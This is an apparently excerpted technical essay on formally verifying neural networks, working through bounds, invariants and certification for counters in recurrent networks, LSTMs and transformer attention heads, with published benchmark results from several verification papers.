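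SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. To check whether *z* can exceed 2.5, a solver might first assume that *y*₁ is negative. Then *z* is ReLU(*y*₂), which is at most 2, so *z* cannot exceed 2.5. The solver records that *y*₁ cannot be negative in any counterexample and never tries that case again. Reluplex, an early SMT solver for ReLU networks, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons, according to Zhang and colleagues. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, combines learning from failed assumptions with faster methods for computing bounds.

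All these methods can take exponential time. The paper that introduced Reluplex proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which suggests that no exact method can avoid this. Once the sign of every ReLU input is given, the network is linear, so a linear program can quickly check whether that pattern of signs allows a counterexample. Finding such a pattern is hard because a network can encode 3-SAT, which is like the 2-SAT problem described earlier but has three terms in each clause.

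One way to build such a network represents each variable by an input *p* between 0 and 1, and its negation by 1 − *p*. For a clause whose three terms have the values *a*, *b* and *c*, it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

When all inputs are 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The first output is the sum of this value over all clauses. The second output adds up *p* − ReLU(2*p* − 1) over all variables and is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The formula can be satisfied if and only if some input makes the first output equal the number of clauses and the second output equal 0. A fast exact method for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

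This result concerns the hardest networks, so it doesn't rule out quick proofs for a particular counter. If most ReLUs keep the same sign over the whole input set, the proof needs few splits. Most results use small boxes around single images as input sets. A wider set, such as all bracket strings up to a given depth, is likely to make more ReLUs unstable.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

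Certified training makes tight bounds a goal of training. At each step, it computes bounds on the network's outputs over a whole set of inputs and penalizes the worst result that these bounds allow. The original version uses intervals and combines two losses:

loss = *κ* × (loss on the actual input) + (1 − *κ*) × (worst loss allowed by the intervals)

The weight *κ* falls during training, so the network learns the task first and then becomes easier to verify. The best methods are still based on intervals, even though interval bounds are loose. Singh and colleagues explain that more precise analyses often complicate the optimization so much that training produces a worse network.

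Later methods reduce the penalty. CROWN-IBP uses linear bounds for the final output and intervals for the layers before it. SABR applies intervals only to a small box around a harmful change that an attack found. MTL-IBP combines the interval loss with the loss on such attacks. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned all four methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each method, the table gives the setting they list with the highest certified accuracy, the share of images for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the correct answer. The column headings give the largest permitted change to each pixel value.

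| Method | Ordinary / certified accuracy, 2/255 | Ordinary / certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% |
| SABR | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% |

Kaulen and colleagues note that networks trained for these changes generally do far worse on unaltered data than conventionally trained ones. Even the best misclassify about a fifth of unaltered images when trained for the smaller change, and nearly half when trained for the larger one. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers followed common practice and tuned the settings on the test images. For the smaller change, tuning on separate images gave consistently worse results. For the larger change, they found little improvement since the first interval-based methods.

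The same technique could train a small counter from scratch by penalizing the largest difference the bounds allow between the reading and the reference count. The loss of accuracy might be smaller than for photographs, since an exact counter needs only a few simple weights, but we can't tell from the image results. Retraining an existing language model could also change the mechanism that researchers had found, so they would have to repeat the probing and substitution experiments before certifying the new count.

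## Bounding a counter over many steps

A recurrent counter repeats the same step for every symbol, so an error made in one step carries into the next. A proof has to bound the accumulated error, and the two main methods are unrolling and finding an inductive invariant. Unrolling copies the step a fixed number of times and analyses the copies as one long network. An inductive invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Both methods are easier to follow on a counter simple enough to work out by hand.

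### A counter that leaks

Take a counter *c* that starts at 0 and reads only brackets. With *f* = 0.9999, its update is

on "(": *c* becomes *fc* + 1

on ")": *c* becomes *fc* − 1

The rest of the network treats the string as complete when *c* is at most 0.5. This counter behaves like an LSTM cell with exact additions and a forget gate of 0.9999, so it loses 0.01 per cent of its value at every step.

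After *n* opening brackets, the counter *c* holds 1 + *f* + … + *f*ⁿ⁻¹, which equals (1 − *f*ⁿ)/(1 − *f*). For 500 brackets that is about 487.7. It then falls to 1.19 after the 475th closing bracket and to 0.19 after the 476th. At that point the network treats the string as complete, 24 brackets too early. The counter has stayed between 0 and 500, so a range check would not have raised an alarm by then.

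Shallower nests cause no trouble. If all *n* brackets open and then all close, the counter ends at

*c*(end) = −(1 − *f*ⁿ)² / (1 − *f*)

One step earlier, with a single bracket still open, the counter holds (*c*(end) + 1)/*f*. This is 0.513 for a nest of depth 70 and 0.4995 for depth 71, so a single nest works up to depth 70.

The length of time a bracket stays open matters as well as the depth, because the counter leaks that whole time. If a string has one opening bracket followed by repeated "()", the depth never exceeds 2, but the counter slowly falls. After 4,057 symbols it has dropped below 0.5, although the first bracket is still open.

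### Unrolling for a fixed number of steps

An unrolled network has no loop, so every method for a single pass applies to it. The leaking counter is particularly easy because its steps are affine, so linear bound propagation adds no error. A linear program can also include the depth limit. For strings of 100 brackets that never nest deeper than 50, the program would bound the error in the reading by about 0.37, so the counter classifies all of these strings correctly.

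Real networks have non-linear steps, and proofs that unroll them soon take a lot of computation. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) points out that unrolling a network with *n* memory units for *t* steps adds (*t* − 1) × *n* neurons, and the time for an exact proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The proof also covers only the chosen number of steps.

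### Why bounds grow, and what widening does about it

A tool can keep one description of the state and update it at every step instead of copying the network, as the interval analysis did with the five-line loop. For the leaking counter, the interval starts at [0, 0] and becomes [−1, 1], then [−1.9999, 1.9999], with each end moving outwards by slightly less at each step. The upper end approaches 10,000, where the leak removes exactly the 1 that an opening bracket adds, but it doesn't get there in any finite number of steps. *Data-driven and Model-based Verification* (2015) describes the same behaviour in control systems. The set of states reachable within *k* steps grows with *k* towards a limit set, and computing the limit set step by step can take infinitely many iterations.

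This growth is real, since a long enough run of opening brackets does bring the counter close to 10,000. The analysis adds further growth because the tool widens the bounds at each non-linear function and must treat the extra values as possible at the next step. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, identify neurons whose input can be either positive or negative as the main source of this widening. The recurrent connections carry the excess forward, and it builds up with the length of the sequence.

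Widening avoids endless iteration by jumping ahead. Basic widening would replace the growing interval with (−∞, +∞). Narrowing recovered a finite bound for the earlier loop because the loop condition kept `j` at 10 or below, but it can't do so for the bracket counter, which has no such condition and stays at infinity after another step. A common variant of widening jumps to the next value on a prepared list, such as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The analyser tries 1,000 and finds that one more step could give 1,000.9, so it moves on to 10,000. One more step from 10,000 gives exactly 10,000, so the interval [−10,000, 10,000] is an inductive invariant, which the analyser finds after a handful of steps.

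This is a valid range certificate for bracket strings of any length, at least in exact arithmetic. It could rule out an overflow, but it does not help determine whether the network correctly detects when a string is complete, because an error of half a unit can change that result.

### An invariant for the error

A more useful invariant needs the reference count. Let *n* be the true depth before a step and let *e* = *c* − *n* be the error. A bracket adds the same number *s*, either 1 or −1, to both counts. The new error is

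*e*′ = (*fc* + *s*) − (*n* + *s*) = *f*(*e* + *n*) − *n* = *fe* − (1 − *f*)*n*

The symbol cancels, leaving only the depth. The new error is a weighted average of the old error *e* and −*n*, with weights 0.9999 and 0.0001.

Now let the input set contain only strings whose depth stays between 0 and *D*. Then −*n* always lies in [−*D*, 0]. If *e* lies there too, so does any average of the two. The error starts at 0, which is in the interval, so

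−*D* ≤ *e* ≤ 0 after any number of steps

This took one line of argument because the analysis bounds the difference between *c* and *n* directly.

The invariant shows that the counter is never too high, so the network always recognises a complete string as complete. The only possible mistake is to classify a string as complete too early, and ruling that out requires *e* to stay above −0.5. The invariant allows *e* to fall to −*D*, which is −1 at best, so it does not rule out this mistake for strings of unlimited length.

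For a limited number of steps the same recurrence gives more. Each step adds at most (1 − *f*)*D* to the size of the error and shrinks what was there before by the factor *f*. After *T* steps,

|*e*| ≤ (1 − *f*)*D*(1 + *f* + … + *f*ᵀ⁻¹) = *D*(1 − *f*ᵀ)

This stays below 0.5 for 100 steps at depth 50 and for 1,053 steps at depth 5. Within those limits, the network classifies every string correctly.

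The bound is cautious because it assumes that the string stays at its maximum depth throughout. For depth 50 and 100 steps, it gives 0.498, while unrolling gives about 0.37. At depth 70 it covers only 71 steps, although a single nest of that depth works and has 140 brackets. At depth 2 it covers 2,876 steps, and the shortest string that fails has 4,057 symbols.

A finer invariant can recover some of what is lost. At depth 1 the only possible strings are "()()()…", and one can keep a separate range for each depth:

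- With no bracket open, *e* is at least −1/(1 + *f*), or about −0.500025.
- With one bracket open, *e* is at least −*f*/(1 + *f*), or about −0.499975.

An opening bracket leads from the first range into the second, and a closing bracket leads back. The pair of ranges is therefore inductive, and it proves that the reading stays above 0.5 while a bracket is open. The network handles these strings correctly at any length, by a margin of 0.000025. At depth 2 the same claim is false, so no invariant can prove it.

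### Gates that vary

The forget gate in a trained LSTM varies with the input and the previous output, so an analysis can at best enclose it in a range. If that range is 0.9998 to 1, the error bound becomes *D*(1 − 0.9998ᵀ), and the guarantee at depth 50 shrinks from 100 steps to 50. The proof must allow for the lowest value even if the gate never takes it. Tighter bounds on one step therefore lengthen the guarantee fairly directly.

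The additions vary too. Say that each step changes the counter by an amount within *η* of the correct 1 or −1, while the forget gate stays at 0.9999. The error bound is then

|*e*| ≤ (*D* + *η*/(1 − *f*)) × (1 − *f*ᵀ)

With *η* = 0.001, the guarantee at depth 5 drops from 1,053 steps to 338, and the limit for unlimited length rises from 5 to 15. The leak that causes the drift also limits the other errors. With a forget gate of exactly 1, errors in the additions could accumulate without bound.

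### Searching for invariants automatically

The argument for the leaking counter depended on choosing the right variable and guessing the right interval. No algorithm can do this for every program, so practical tools search only for invariants of a fixed form. RnnVerify, a tool by Jacoby and colleagues, uses straight lines as bounds. For each memory unit, it searches for two slopes such that the unit's value always lies between the two slopes multiplied by the number of completed steps.

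Their running example happens to be a counter. Its memory *m* starts at 0 and becomes ReLU(*m* + *x*) at each step, where *x* is between −3 and 3. The property is that the result stays below 16 for five steps. The candidate invariant is that *m* is at most 3(*t* − 1) before step *t*, and the proof goes as follows:

1. Before step 1, *m* is 0, and 3(1 − 1) is also 0.
2. If *m* is at most 3(*t* − 1) before step *t*, the result of the step is at most 3(*t* − 1) + 3 = 3*t*. That is the candidate's limit for the next step.
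3. At step 5 the result is therefore at most 15.

The tool checks the last two points with queries about a single copy of the network, in which *m* and *t* are ordinary inputs. The size of these queries doesn't depend on the number of steps. The slope is too small if point 2 fails and too large if point 3 fails, so the tool can use binary search to look for a suitable one. Layers with several memory units are harder because each unit's slope depends on the others. The tool finds its first candidates for these layers by mixed-integer programming.

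On the leaking counter, the best line of this kind bounds the error by (1 − *f*)*DT*. The table compares it with the curved bound *D*(1 − *f*ᵀ).

| Depth limit | Steps guaranteed by the curved bound | Steps guaranteed by the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,931 | 4,999 |
| 2 | 2,876 | 2,499 |
| 5 | 1,053 | 999 |
| 50 | 100 | 99 |

The line is almost as good as the invariant over a small number of steps, but it gets worse as the steps increase. After 100,000 steps at depth 5, it allows an error of 50, ten times the largest error the invariant allows.

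Jacoby and colleagues saw the same weakness. They trained six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each, with a few memory units in one or two layers followed by ordinary layers. For 25 inputs and every length from 2 to 20 steps, they asked whether changing the input by up to 0.01 could make the runner-up speaker overtake the network's first choice. RnnVerify proved that it could not in 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67 per cent) and left the rest undecided. The median time was about 5 seconds. The table gives the number of inputs, out of 25, for which RnnVerify found a proof.

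| Memory units (first + second layer) | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The method's success seems to depend more on the number of memory units in a layer than on the number of steps. With two units per layer it never failed, but with eight in one layer it almost always failed by step 5. Where it works, it handles long sequences far better than unrolling does. On a smaller network, it settled a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool RNSVerify ran for 24 hours without producing an answer.

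These numbers are encouraging for a counter that occupies one or two memory units, but they come from simple ReLU networks, and the team left LSTMs to future work. Each query also covered only small changes to one recording, held constant over time, which is a much smaller input set than all bracket strings up to some depth.

Another way to find an invariant is to compute the reachable states for a number of steps and then look for a region that the next step maps into itself. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues did this in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* for small ReLU networks that receive a noisy signal for about a hundred steps and then output whether it pointed left or right. They tracked the reachable states exactly at first, as polytopes (regions with flat sides), and approximately later. Finding invariants was feasible because the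 network has only a few modes of operation, each lasting many steps. One of their properties tests whether the network adds up all the evidence it receives, which makes this task the closest to counting of the recurrent-network tasks discussed here.

### Bounding the products in an LSTM

An LSTM adds a difficulty that ReLU networks don't have. It multiplies a sigmoid by a tanh, and another sigmoid by the old cell state, and the graphs of these products are curved surfaces. A linear bound on such a surface is a plane that stays entirely above or below it, and there is no simple formula for the best one. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, find a lower plane in two stages:

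1. They pick 100 random points in the rectangle of possible inputs and use a linear program to find the plane that lies closest below the surface at those points. It may still cut through the surface somewhere else.
2. They calculate the largest violation and lower the plane by that amount. This is an exact calculation, because the extreme point must lie at a corner or where a derivative is zero, and there are only a few such places to check.

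An upper plane works the same way. As with the slopes for ReLU, the plane that fits most closely is not always the best one for proving the final property. The verifier Prover therefore computes five candidate planes for each product and uses gradient descent to search for the mixture that gives the tightest final bound. Any mixture of the planes is still a valid bound. In a small worked example, single planes show only that the margin between two outputs is at least −0.11. The mixture raises this lower bound to 0.01, which is positive and so proves the property.

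The table gives the share of correctly classified handwritten digits for which Prover certified that changes of up to 0.01 per pixel would not alter the classification. The network receives each image in slices, one per step.

| Steps | LSTM layers | Units per layer | Single planes | Mixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 89% | 91% |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 65% | 95% |
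| 4 | 1 | 128 | 95% | 95% |
| 7 | 1 | 32 | 56% | 63% |

Increasing the number of steps from four to seven reduced the number of successful proofs by nearly a third, while increasing the number of units from 32 to 128 did not reduce it. Ryou and colleagues attribute the drop to precision loss that accumulates from step to step. They also found that proofs succeed only for much smaller changes to the first slice than to the last, because slack in the bounds from the first slice passes through every later step.

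They also tested the method on spoken words. For a network with two layers of 32 units and recordings averaging about 15 steps, single planes certified 86 per cent of the recordings against very quiet noise and 70 per cent against noise 10 decibels louder. For a harder task with 35 words and two layers of 50 units, mixed planes certified 75 and 46 per cent at two even quieter noise levels. The largest network they tried had four layers of 256 units, so size alone is not the obstacle.

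Lin and Hong try to repair proofs that fail because the linear bounds are too loose. Their method picks a neuron at a particular step whose input range includes zero, splits the range in two, and recalculates all later steps for each half. Splitting at an early step therefore tightens the bounds at every step after it. To limit the number of cases, the method estimates which neurons influence the result most, considers only the top five, and allows at most 31 refinements. It splits ReLU inputs at zero, but for LSTM gates it looks for the point that leaves the least area between the upper and lower bounds.

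Their tests used simple recurrent networks with 16 to 128 hidden units over 8 to 45 steps, and LSTMs with 4 to 32 hidden units over up to 7 steps. For each of 50 inputs, they increased the permitted change until the basic method failed, then checked whether splitting could recover the proof at that level. The results therefore show how often splitting recovers a proof in borderline cases, but give little indication of how often the method succeeds overall.

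| Network | Shorter sequences | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 16 units | 35 of 50 (8 steps) | 16 of 50 (32 steps) |
| Tanh, 64 units | 30 of 50 (8 steps) | 4 of 50 (32 steps) |
| LSTM, 8 units | 38 of 49 (2 steps) | 15 of 50 (7 steps) |

Splitting rescues fewer failed proofs as sequences lengthen, because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated looseness in the bounds. This is discouraging for an LSTM counter, because measured counting errors begin after hundreds of steps, while the published LSTM proofs cover sequences of up to about 15 steps on average in the speech tests and 7 in the tests with splitting. Each proof also covers only inputs close to one known input. A counter may be easier to bound than a classifier, since its gates should stay near 0 or 1 and vary little, but none of these studies tested one.

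### Exact methods and unlimited length

Some tools avoid slack. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) compute the exact set of reachable states of a ReLU network as a collection of star sets, without unrolling the network, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*. They report that this is 10 times faster than RNSVerify, and that an approximate version is 100 to 5,000 times faster than earlier methods. But each unstable ReLU can split a star set in two at every step, so *n* memory units may produce 2ⁿᵀ star sets over *T* steps, or 2¹⁶⁰ for 8 units and 20 steps.

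Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, represent all the reachable states with a single hybrid zonotope. This is a zonotope with extra symbols that can only be −1 or 1, one for each unstable ReLU at each step. The description grows only in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs, but finding exact limits on a variable requires solving mixed-integer programs, which is still hard. The engineer can set a maximum number of two-valued symbols. The method then assigns them to the ReLUs with the largest triangles and encloses the others in the usual way. The paper's example has 10 hidden neurons and runs for five steps.

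Counting itself creates a more basic obstacle when the input length is unlimited. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves that, with unlimited length and exact arithmetic, no algorithm can decide for every state-space model whether some input produces a certain output. The proof builds a layer with two exact counters, each adding or subtracting 1 as the input directs. Later layers check whether the input describes a valid run of a Minsky machine, a simple computer whose only memory is two counters. The question then amounts to whether that machine ever halts, which is known to be undecidable. The result holds even if the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

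The question is decidable on real hardware, which uses a fixed number of bits. Alsmann and Lange show that if any input produces the output, some input of limited length does too, although the limit can be exponential in the size of the model and the number of bits. For example, a lone counter stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible states, so if some string takes it out of range, a string of at most 65,535 symbols does too. A computer can check all those states in moments. But an LSTM with 32 units stores 64 numbers of 16 bits each between steps, so it has up to 2¹⁰²⁴ states, far too many to list. A proof for unlimited length is therefore much more realistic if the counter can be separated from the rest of the network.

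Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that unrolling takes too much computation, that invariants are often too loose, and that the usual over-approximations contain internal states that no real history could produce. Their alternative, developed for agents that act in an environment, is to run the agent, collect the internal states that occur, and train a classifier to recognise such states. They then estimate by sampling what share of these states leads to bad behaviour, with a stated margin of error and confidence level.

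That is a reasonable way to measure how often a network fails in familiar conditions. It protects much less well against silent failures on unfamiliar input, because the sample reflects what the network usually encounters. The shortest string of depth 2 on which the leaking counter goes wrong is an opening bracket followed by 2,028 copies of "()", which would hardly ever appear in such a sample.

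## Bounding variables inside transformers

A transformer computes a count in a fixed number of layers instead of adding to it symbol by symbol, so a proof doesn't have to follow an error through hundreds of steps. But a single layer is harder to bound than a step of an LSTM. An attention head computes a query vector *q* from the current token, and a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ from each token *j* it can attend to. With *m* entries in each query and key, it then calculates

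score: *s*ⱼ = *q*·*k*ⱼ / √*m*

weight: *a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

output: *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

Transformers compute their attention weights with a formula called the softmax. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for transformers by extending linear bound propagation to them. This was difficult because transformers multiply together quantities that depend on the input, and because the result at each position depends on all the other positions.

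### Products of queries and keys

The graph of a product is shaped like a saddle, and planes bound it from above and below, as they do for the products in an LSTM. Let one entry *q* of the query lie in [*q*₋, *q*₊] and the matching entry *k* of the key in [*k*₋, *k*₊]. Two planes touch the saddle from above:

*qk* ≤ *k*₊*q* + *q*₋*k* − *q*₋*k*₊

*qk* ≤ *k*₋*q* + *q*₊*k* − *q*₊*k*₋

Shi and colleagues always use the first plane, which can give a loose bound. For example, let *x* and *y* lie in [−1, 1], and let the query be (*x*, *x*) and the key (*y*, −*y*). The unscaled score is *xy* − *xy* = 0 for every input. The first plane gives upper bounds of 1 + *x* − *y* and 1 + *x* + *y* on the two products. Their sum is 2 + 2*x*, which can reach 4, while plain intervals give an upper bound of 2.

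Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both planes. They write the lower of the two as

min(*U*₁, *U*₂) = *U*₁ − ReLU(*U*₁ − *U*₂)

and replace the ReLU with a line of slope *α* between 0 and 1, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs. The result is a mixture of the two planes with weights 1 − *α* and *α*, and every such mixture is a valid bound. One version of their method picks *α* = 0 or *α* = 1 by a quick rule. The other optimizes all the slopes by gradient steps. In the small case, *α* = 0.5 gives an upper bound of 1 for each product and 2 for the score. No mixture does better, because every mixed plane has height 1 at *x* = *y* = 0.

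They compared their method with that of Shi and colleagues on ten sentiment classifiers, changing one word's embedding at a time and searching for the largest change they could prove harmless. The methods performed about equally on one-layer models, but on six-layer models optimizing the slopes verified changes up to 3.6 times as large. The average six-layer search on film reviews took 974 seconds instead of 11. The typical gain may be much smaller, since in a separate test on a three-layer model, optimizing the slopes improved the proved margin between the two classes by only 0.5 per cent on average.

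Better slopes can't recover all the lost precision. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that a method which bounds one operation at a time must add up the worst cases of the individual curved terms, even if no input produces them together. Within a single layer, this holds for any choice of slopes. To get the correct answer of 0 in the small case, a tool has to keep the two products as products until they cancel.

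### From scores to a count

The softmax turns uncertainty about scores into uncertainty about weights, and a counter can tolerate very little of it. Take again the head that gives 50 tokens the same score and outputs 0.1 because 5 of them are opening brackets. Later layers can multiply by 50 to recover the count. Now suppose a tool can prove only that each score is within 0.1 of the common value. The output is largest if every bracket has the highest permitted score and every other token the lowest:

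5e^0.1 / (5e^0.1 + 45e^−0.1) ≈ 0.119

The smallest output is about 0.083, so the recovered count lies between 4.2 and 6.0. To prove that it rounds to 5, the tool would have to bound the scores to within 0.053. This tolerance falls to 0.020 with 25 brackets among 50 tokens, and to 0.001 with 500 among 1,000.

Shi and colleagues bound the softmax in parts, treating the exponential, the reciprocal of the sum and the final product separately. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) bounds the softmax as a whole. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) find the exact minimum and maximum of the output when the values are fixed and each score has its own interval. They prove that each extreme occurs with every score at one end of its interval. When the tokens are sorted by value, the scores on one side of some threshold are at their upper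 ends and the rest are at their lower ends. For 50 tokens, this leaves 51 cases to check instead of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

The improvement was large on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones using 49 image patches: the share of correctly classified images that they could certify rose from 46.5 to 92.5 per cent at a radius of 0.03. On a one-block model of clothing images with further layers after the attention, the share of all images that they could certify rose only from 5.6 to 14.0 per cent at a radius of 0.02. They did not test deep transformers with layer normalization.

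Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no method that uses only the score intervals can do better, so a tighter bound needs information that the intervals omit. If a change to the input raises all 50 scores by 0.1, the weights stay the same and the count is still 5. Separate intervals don't record that the scores move together, so the bound must also cover the case where the brackets' scores rise while the others fall. The intervals also omit any link between a token's score and its value. In Ataei's example, a token's score rises as its value falls. No input gives both the highest score and the highest value, but a bound based on separate ranges combines them.

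### Layer normalization limits size but not error

Subtracting the mean in layer normalization is an affine step and loses no precision. Dividing by the standard deviation can produce enormous bounds when the proved lower limit on the standard deviation is close to zero. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain intervals reach widths of around 10¹⁵ after this step in BERT-tiny, a small language model. Ataei calculates that bounding the variance one entry at a time overstates its curved part by a factor of 767 in GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries. Most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested leave out the division, so the results for those models avoid this difficulty.

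Normalization also provides a limit for free. Before the learned rescaling, the *d* entries of a normalized vector add up to 0, and their squares add up to at most *d*. If one entry is *z*, the others add up to −*z*, so their squares add up to at least *z*²/(*d* − 1). Therefore

*z*² + *z*²/(*d* − 1) ≤ *d*,  which gives |*z*| ≤ √(*d* − 1)

For GPT-2 small, the limit on normalized vectors is 27.7. It holds for every input and at every depth, so Zhang and colleagues use it to reset their bounds after each normalization. The limit doesn't apply to the residual stream itself, but GPT-2 normalizes the input of every attention and feed-forward block, so each block can add only a limited amount to the stream. Since the number of layers is fixed, the residual stream is limited too, although its limit may be very high.

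A linear readout placed after the normalization therefore has a range certificate for texts of any length, without any search for an invariant. The certificate is almost worthless, because it would hold just as well if the count were wrong. It also suggests that a transformer's counter will fail by losing resolution rather than by growing too large. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and a simple case shows how it could happen. Suppose the residual stream stores the count *n* as a length along one direction, and everything else in the vector has a length of 100 and is perpendicular to it. Leaving out the mean, the normalized vector's component in the count direction is

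√768 × *n* / √(*n*² + 100²)

Going from 10 to 11 changes this value by 0.27, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 changes it by 0.00027. Numbers near 27 are 0.125 apart in bfloat16, so a single bfloat16 entry couldn't register the second change. Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids this particular problem by storing counts along a curve, but a curve of limited size has to fit more counts into the same space as the range grows. Bai and Mehrotra found that the activations for high counts lie closer together, which is consistent with this crowding but could have other causes.

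For a transformer, the useful property is therefore the error bound, with a tolerance small enough that neighbouring counts can be distinguished at the top of the range.

### Certifying what an attention head does

Researchers usually establish what a head does by looking at its weights on individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues test whether such findings still hold when every number in the prompt's embeddings can change by up to a small radius. They describe the possible activations with constrained polynomial zonotopes. Unlike an ordinary zonotope, a polynomial one allows products and powers of the noise symbols, and a constrained one admits only symbol values that satisfy given polynomial equations:

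activations = *c* + *g*₁*ε*₁ + *g*₂*ε*₂ + *g*₃*ε*₁*ε*₂ + *g*₄*ε*₁² + …, subject to equations in the *ε*'s

The products matter because when a query and a key are both linear in the symbols, their score is exactly quadratic in those symbols. In the small case above, with *x* = *ε*₁ and *y* = *ε*₂, the score is *ε*₁*ε*₂ − *ε*₁*ε*₂ = 0. The equations can express the fact that a head's attention weights sum to 1.

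Zhang and colleagues certify three properties of a head:

- **Top-*k* stability.** The same *k* tokens receive the largest weights throughout the neighbourhood.
- **Evidence mass.** The total weight on a chosen set of tokens never falls below a threshold.
- **Entropy.** The quantity −Σ *a*ⱼ log *a*ⱼ stays within calculated limits. It is 0 when one token has all the weight and highest when all tokens have equal weight.

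Their example of what the sum adds has three weights:

*a*₁ in [0.5, 0.7],  *a*₂ in [0.3, 0.5],  *a*₃ in [0.2, 0.4]

To show that the first token always has the largest weight, a tool must rule out *a*₂ ≥ *a*₁. If it treats the weights as independent, *a*₁ and *a*₂ can both be 0.5, so the proof fails. But the weights must sum to 1, and their lower limits already do, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The difference *a*₂ − *a*₁ is therefore always −0.2. The third weight never exceeds the first in either analysis.

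The example leaves only one possibility, but the constraint that the weights sum to 1 also helps when they can vary. Let *a*₁ lie in [0.4, 0.7], *a*₂ in [0.2, 0.42] and *a*₃ in [0.05, 0.1]. The ranges of *a*₁ and *a*₂ overlap, but *a*₂ and *a*₃ together are at most 0.52, so *a*₁ is at least 0.48 and always the largest. Verifiers had used this constraint before, and *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) mentions it as one of the techniques in an earlier method.

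To check top-1 stability, the tool can skip the softmax because the token with the highest score always has the largest weight. It subtracts the leading token's score from each competitor's and checks that the difference stays negative. Evidence mass is the closest of the three to a count. In the head that weights all tokens equally, the mass on the opening brackets is their share of the text, so lower and upper bounds on that mass would also bound the count.

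### Results on GPT-2

Earlier interpretability research had identified heads 0.1 and 0.10, both in the first layer of GPT-2 small, as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts that contain a repeated name. The table shows the share of prompts on which they certified that the most-attended token stays the same.

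| Head | Shows the expected attention on unaltered prompts | Radius 0.0005 | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

At the smallest radius, they certified head 0.10 on every prompt and head 0.1 on just one. They say that looking at single prompts would miss this difference, which is only partly true, because head 0.1 already behaved as expected on far fewer of the unaltered prompts than head 0.10. But certification also shows head 0.1 falling from 36 prompts to 1, which an engineer who relied on both heads would want to know.

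According to Zhang and colleagues, the radii of these neighbourhoods, 0.001 to 0.002, cover only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. Each neighbourhood therefore contains no text except the original prompt, and a count certified over it would apply only to that prompt. The method also accepts other sets. In one test on BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues used a set containing five paraphrases of a sentence and everything between them, and could still certify some of the first-layer attention.

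Deeper layers need another technique. If the tool passes the polynomial description through one layer after another, it collects so many extra terms that the bounds become useless, and by the second layer of GPT-2 small it certifies nothing. Zhang and colleagues instead treat all the earlier layers as one function *f* and approximate it near the actual input *x*₀:

*f*(*x*₀ + *δ*) = *f*(*x*₀) + *Jδ* + remainder

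The matrix *J*, called the Jacobian, records how fast each output changes with each input. For GPT-2 small, the method keeps the 128 largest of *J*'s 6,144 columns and puts the rest into the remainder. The next table compares how often the method certified the most-attended token with how often random search and gradient-based attacks failed to change it.

| Model and layer | Radius | Certified | Withstood attack | Intervals | CROWN |
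|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 small, third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 21.9% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% |

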